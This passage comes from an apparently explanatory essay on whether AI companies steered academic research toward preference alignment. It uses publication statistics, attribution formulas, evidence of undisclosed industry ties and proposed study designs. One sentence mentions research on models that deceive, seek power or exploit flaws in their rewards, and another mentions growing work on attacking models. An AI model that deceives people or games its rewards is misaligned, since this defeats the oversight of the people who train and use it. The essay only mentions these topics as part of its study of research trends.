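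A language model also sorted the papers, based on their titles and abstracts, into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, the safety of AI agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security. Strauss and colleagues name three OpenAI models as the classifier in different places, so it is unclear which model did which part of the work.

They also divided credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the paper counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Every row below except the first uses these adjusted counts.

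| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 795 | 383 |
| The same, with credit divided | 438 | 255 |
| Safety share of generative AI papers | 12% | 16% |
| Citations per generative AI paper | 22 | 78 |
| Papers on misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Papers on medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Papers on hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 |

The universities wrote about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies, but more than six times as many on misinformation and only slightly more on errors. The small gap on errors fits commercial incentives, since a chatbot that makes things up is hard to sell. Companies' safety research leaned toward alignment and testing, while ethics and bias were far more prominent in the universities' research.

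None of this evidence separates preference alignment from other alignment research, because the alignment category also included work on deception, power-seeking and models that exploit flaws in their rewards. The data also lack a usable record of the InstructGPT paper, even though it had about 13,000 citations by then.

The bigger problem is that the study compares companies with universities, while the exposure test requires comparing academics who have company ties with those who don't. A professor with a Google grant and a colleague with no company ties both count as academic. Strauss and colleagues gave each author a single affiliation, so a student who listed both Stanford and Google would count for only one of them. They found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups but note that researchers constantly move between them.

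The companies' focus on alignment may also have a cause that has little to do with customers. Concern about catastrophic risks from AI spread through the companies and eventually reached universities, through centers such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. An academic who took up alignment out of this concern would look just like one who did it to get a job.

Even a study that separated academics with company ties from those without would have to account for selection. Klinger and colleagues found that 60% of companies' AI papers had a university co-author, and that companies worked most with the universities whose research was cited most. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, a 2021 study of academics who move to companies, suggests that companies may also recruit people already associated with important technologies. Academics with company ties might therefore have reached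 preference alignment first without any help from companies.

### From a difference to a share

Suppose a study did find a difference. Let $e$ be the share of academics whom a channel reached, $p_1$ the share of those academics who work on preference alignment, and $p_0$ the share among academics the channel didn't reach. If the channel caused the whole difference, it accounts for this fraction of everyone working on the topic:

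$$\text{attributable share} = \frac{e\,(p_1 - p_0)}{e\,p_1 + (1-e)\,p_0}$$

The numerator counts the people the channel added to the topic, and the denominator counts everyone working on it. The following values are illustrative: $e = 0.20$ (in line with the one-in-five ceiling on joint papers), $p_1 = 0.30$ and $p_0 = 0.15$. Of 1,000 academics, the channel reaches 200, and 60 of them work on preference alignment. Of the other 800, 120 work on it, for a total of 180. Without the channel, only 30 of the 200 would have chosen the topic, so the channel accounts for the other 30 of the 60, or about 17% of the 180.

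| Illustrative case | $e$ | $p_1$ | $p_0$ | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 17% |
| The channel reaches more people | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 23% |
| Ties triple the chance of choosing the topic | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 29% |
| Ties raise the chance by a third | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 6% |

The channel accounts for a larger share of the growth than of the people. If 50 of the 1,000 academics had already worked on the topic before ChatGPT, the field grew by 130 people, and the channel's 30 make up 23% of that growth.

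A channel that doubles people's chance of choosing a topic can still explain only a small part of the field if it reaches few of them. But the formula is right only if $p_0$ is the rate at which the tied academics would have chosen the topic without their ties, so the estimated share could be too high or too low. If companies picked people who already liked the subject, and 25% of them would have chosen it anyway, the channel added only 10 people and its share is 6%. The estimate is too low if the tied academics' papers drew in others. For example, if only 10% of all 1,000 would have taken up the topic without the channel, it added 80 of the 180 people, or 44%.

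### Ties that papers don't mention

To measure $e$, a researcher has to know who has company ties, and papers are an unreliable source for this. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or written papers with their employees. It counted ties that fell within the three to five years for which the journal requires disclosure.

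Readers could have found a tie mentioned in 20% of the articles, but the search found ties for 49%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the authors should have disclosed.

Even 49% is probably too low. The study also checked public records against the CVs of journals' academic editors who list their grants, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded these editors.

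Missing ties distort the estimate in two ways: they make $e$ too small and put tied people in the comparison group. Suppose 490 of 1,000 academics have ties but papers disclose them for only 200, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are 0.30 and 0.15 as before. The true attributable share is then 33%. A study that relied on papers would count the other 290 tied academics among 800 untied ones, and would find that about 20% of those 800 worked on the topic instead of 15%. It would therefore report an attributable share of 9%.

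This example assumes that declared ties are typical of all ties, and AI researchers may disclose more or less than social media researchers do. Counting affiliations instead would miss professors who have company funding but no company co-author. By that measure, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* found a company author on more than a third of NLP papers in 2024.

Ties to companies also vary in strength. In the social media study, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. A yes-or-no measure would count someone who once wrote a paper with a Google employee the same as someone Google had funded for a decade.

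### Hiring leaves nobody to compare

The formula fails completely for hiring. A student doesn't need a job offer, or even an application, to be influenced by the prospect of a job. News of high pay reached every student who used the internet, so $e$ is 1 and the formula shrinks to

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

In the starting case, the observed share of all academics now working on the topic, $p_1$, is 18%. But we can't observe $p_0$, what that share would be if companies weren't hiring. If $p_0$ were 15%, hiring would account for 17% of the field. If it were 6%, hiring would account for 67%.

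Comparing people who got jobs with people who didn't wouldn't show how much hiring influenced research topics, because both groups knew about the jobs. The ICLR comparison has the same limit. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) suggests that graduates may shift toward topics that help them get company jobs, but doesn't investigate further because such influence is hard to quantify.

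Researchers can still compare students who wanted company jobs with those who wanted to be professors, if a survey recorded their plans before the surge. Even this comparison would miss some of the effect, because a would-be professor might take up RLHF in case they end up needing a company job.

Codreanu and colleagues proposed comparing professors just before and just after they get tenure. Tenure eases the pressure to publish but leaves companies' offers about as attractive as before. If professors stopped working on preference alignment once they had tenure, that would be evidence that academic rewards had kept them working on it.

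### Did the topics companies wanted grow faster?

Silva divides safety papers by subject. Multiplying the shares by the yearly totals gives approximate numbers of papers.

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | 19 (56%) | 417 (33%) | 22× |
| Attacking, defending or limiting models | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) | 128× |
| Agent foundations | 6 (18%) | 8 (0.6%) | 1.3× |

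No company needed agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-seeking systems would reason, for a chatbot. Protection against attacks, which every company with a chatbot needed, grew the most. Silva links the change to the release of chat models and says alignment training grew along with it. The 2020 figures rest on only 34 papers, so the growth rates are very rough.

This pattern is consistent with companies steering academic research, but also with the spread of chatbots driving both company demand and academic interest. Once millions of people were using chatbots, academics had a new reason to look for ways to break them, and systems to test their methods on. Theorists of ideal agents got no similar benefit. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, is a more informative case because it grew 22-fold even though companies had less immediate use for it.

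A fair comparison needs two topics that are equally new and interesting and cost the same to study, but only one of which companies want. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) comes close by separating ordinary preference training, which it calls general alignment, from alternatives such as pluralistic alignment, the study of how a model should handle people who disagree about values. It found that by 2025 general alignment made up 82.9% of alignment publications, nearly five times as much as all the alternatives together.

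But its search for general alignment used common terms, including "RLHF" and "instruction tuning", while its searches for the alternatives used rarer ones, such as "lexicographic" and "negotiable alignment". The general methods were also older, and some of the alternatives, such as personalized alignment, have obvious commercial uses. The figure confirms that ordinary preference training dominated, but it doesn't show that companies were the reason.

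Research on bias gives better evidence against the idea that companies steered academic research. Academics could have dropped the topic as companies paid less attention to it, but Silva found that fairness stayed near 40% of AI ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. This figure covers only ethics papers, so fairness may still have declined relative to safety, but academics didn't abandon it for ethical questions that companies preferred.

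A strong pull toward company topics should have drawn researchers away from older language methods. Codreanu and colleagues counted papers on "declining" techniques, such as bag of words, which represents a text by how often each word occurs, and saw no change in the trend by 2023. The academics who took up company topics that year may therefore mostly have been newcomers, or people who added a topic without giving one up, though Khanbayov and Kurban found older specialties shrinking at ACL in later years.

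### Who moved on in 2025?

In 2025, companies shifted their post-training from human preferences to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If companies' demand had drawn academics to preference alignment, academics with company ties should have been the first to leave it after that shift.

Du and colleagues tracked popular preprints, and GRPO's rise among them showed that researchers as a whole moved quickly to new topics. Khanbayov and Kurban likewise describe topics within reinforcement learning replacing one another while reinforcement learning research as a whole keeps growing. Neither study records which researchers had company ties.

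Researchers had good scientific reasons to move to reasoning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that reasoning is a basic ability for AI and that its results are often easy to check. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also shown with its R1 model how well simple methods worked. As in 2023, a company's striking public result reached everyone at the same time as demand changed, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

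Even with good records of who has company ties, a comparison of academics with and without them would be hard to interpret. An academic without ties might stay with DPO because they lack processors, and so seem unaffected by company demand. The test would have to compare tied and untied academics who have similar equipment.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* can't settle the question either, because its search terms don't include verifiable rewards. If a researcher gave up RLHF for mathematics problems, their new work would be missing from the count of alignment papers, and the count wouldn't show that they had left.

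### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how strongly medical researchers resist changing topic by estimating how much money it takes to make them switch. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it sometimes issues funding calls for a subject it has chosen. The estimate is based on these calls.

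Myers measured the distance between a call and a scientist's earlier papers by comparing the terms they used. The similarity of two documents $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{Sim}(a,b) = \sum_j w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b}, \qquad w_{j,x} = \lambda_{j,x}\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_j}}$$

Here $f_j$ is how common topic $j$ is in the whole literature, and $\lambda_{j,x}$ rises with the number of times the topic occurs in document $x$. Sharing a rare topic adds more to two documents' similarity than sharing a common one. For the same $\lambda$, a shared topic found in one paper in a thousand adds 100 times as much as one found in one paper in ten.

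Scientists mostly applied to funding calls that resembled their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, and money mattered much less. Myers's 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

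That is a small move. In the appendix, Myers imagines a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Possible next projects are a dengue vaccine in the same animals, a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a new way to track genetic changes in viruses, each about one standard deviation further away.

Compute grants seem too small to have had much effect on researchers' choice of topic, if the NIH figures for the cost of getting a researcher to switch are taken at face value. Microsoft offered up to $20,000 in autumn 2023, far less than those figures, and most of Amazon's and OpenAI's awards were also well below $1 million a year.

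But changing direction is probably much easier in AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a roboticist who knows reinforcement learning can try DPO on processors the lab already has. Myers also studied scientists who had already published, and a first-year student has less to give up by switching. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls to fill gaps, which suggests that the calls covered subjects scientists liked less than average. In 2023, researchers liked preference alignment more than average, so a smaller sum might have been enough to draw them to it.

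Money may also change what scientists propose more than what they study. In interviews and comments collected in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, researchers described fitting their ideas to what funders wanted. One said that scientists sometimes write large proposals to bring in income and spend a small part of it on the basic research they care about. According to Dinerstein's summary in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019), Myers's working paper found that many scientists returned to their main interests when the money ran out. If AI researchers behave the same way, a surge in alignment proposals would be larger than the lasting change in what they study.

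A grant's length may matter as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants. Longer and larger grants made them less concerned with speed, and longer ones made tenured professors more willing to take risks. Compute credits that expire after six months might therefore favor quick papers, such as a new variant of DPO, whatever subject the company wanted to support.

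### A study that could give an answer

The Stanford proposal of September 2023 is the nearest anyone seems to have come to a direct test. Codreanu and colleagues wanted to see how students and professors responded to events such as ChatGPT's release, using this equation:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha + \sum_t \beta_t D_t + \gamma_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is how much work person $i$ does on a topic in period $t$, and $D_t$ marks a period before or after the event. The coefficients $\beta_t$ measure the response to the event. The term $\gamma_i$ covers whatever stays the same about a person, and $\lambda_t$ covers changes that affect everyone. The constant is $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise.

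ChatGPT reached everyone on the same day. If $\beta_t$ and $\lambda_t$ cover the same periods, no data can separate them. Codreanu and colleagues planned to add a comparison group, such as computer scientists outside AI, but warned that people unaffected by AI would be hard to find.

The study seems never to have appeared. Codreanu lists other work on ties between companies and universities, set in Stanford Research Park. The RePEc page *Mihai Alexandru Codreanu*, which indexes economics papers into autumn 2026, has nothing that matches the proposal. Light, another of the four, later wrote a paper on AI, but it is about how higher education adjusts to technological change.

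Internships and grants are easier to study than ChatGPT because they reach different people at different times. A workable study could start with everyone who began a PhD in machine learning or language processing at a few dozen universities between 2018 and 2023, including those who dropped out or never became known. It would link each person's archived CVs, internship dates and host teams, grant applications and their results, and papers. The Stanford group had also hoped to use code from the code-hosting site GitHub, which could show that a student was experimenting with DPO months before a paper came out.

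For internships, the study would compare students who joined a post-training team in summer 2023 with similar students who joined one in summer 2024. Until the 2024 group starts, it shows what happens to students whom such teams want but who haven't yet interned. The study would measure how much each student publishes on preference alignment without company co-authors. If the 2023 interns publish more of this work than the 2024 group after their summer but not before it, the internship probably changed their direction. Students who take jobs at the company would need separate treatment, since leaving them out would remove the people it had influenced most.

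For grants, the study would compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. Reviewers' scores are imprecise, so the two groups should have had similar interests when they applied. The comparison needs a lot of applicants, however. Amazon's autumn 2025 round had 34 winners. Suppose 20 of them won narrowly, 20 applicants narrowly lost, and the true shares working on preference alignment afterward are 30% and 15%. The standard error of the difference is

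$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{20} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{20}} \approx 0.13$$

With one round, a difference of 0.15 is barely larger than the standard error, so a doubling couldn't be distinguished from chance. Ten such rounds would cut the standard error to 0.04, which is small enough to detect a doubling.

Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants would measure the effect of winning, but not of the call for proposals. Both groups read the same list of topics, and rejected applicants may also have redesigned their research to fit it. If so, both groups would have changed topics and the comparison would show no difference. Adding similar researchers who never applied would help, as would recording what everyone was working on before the call came out.

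The main obstacle is access to application records. Myers could study applications because the NIH keeps them and let an outsider use them. The companies hold the equivalent lists of people they rejected for grants and internships, so a study of the companies' influence on universities would need their permission.
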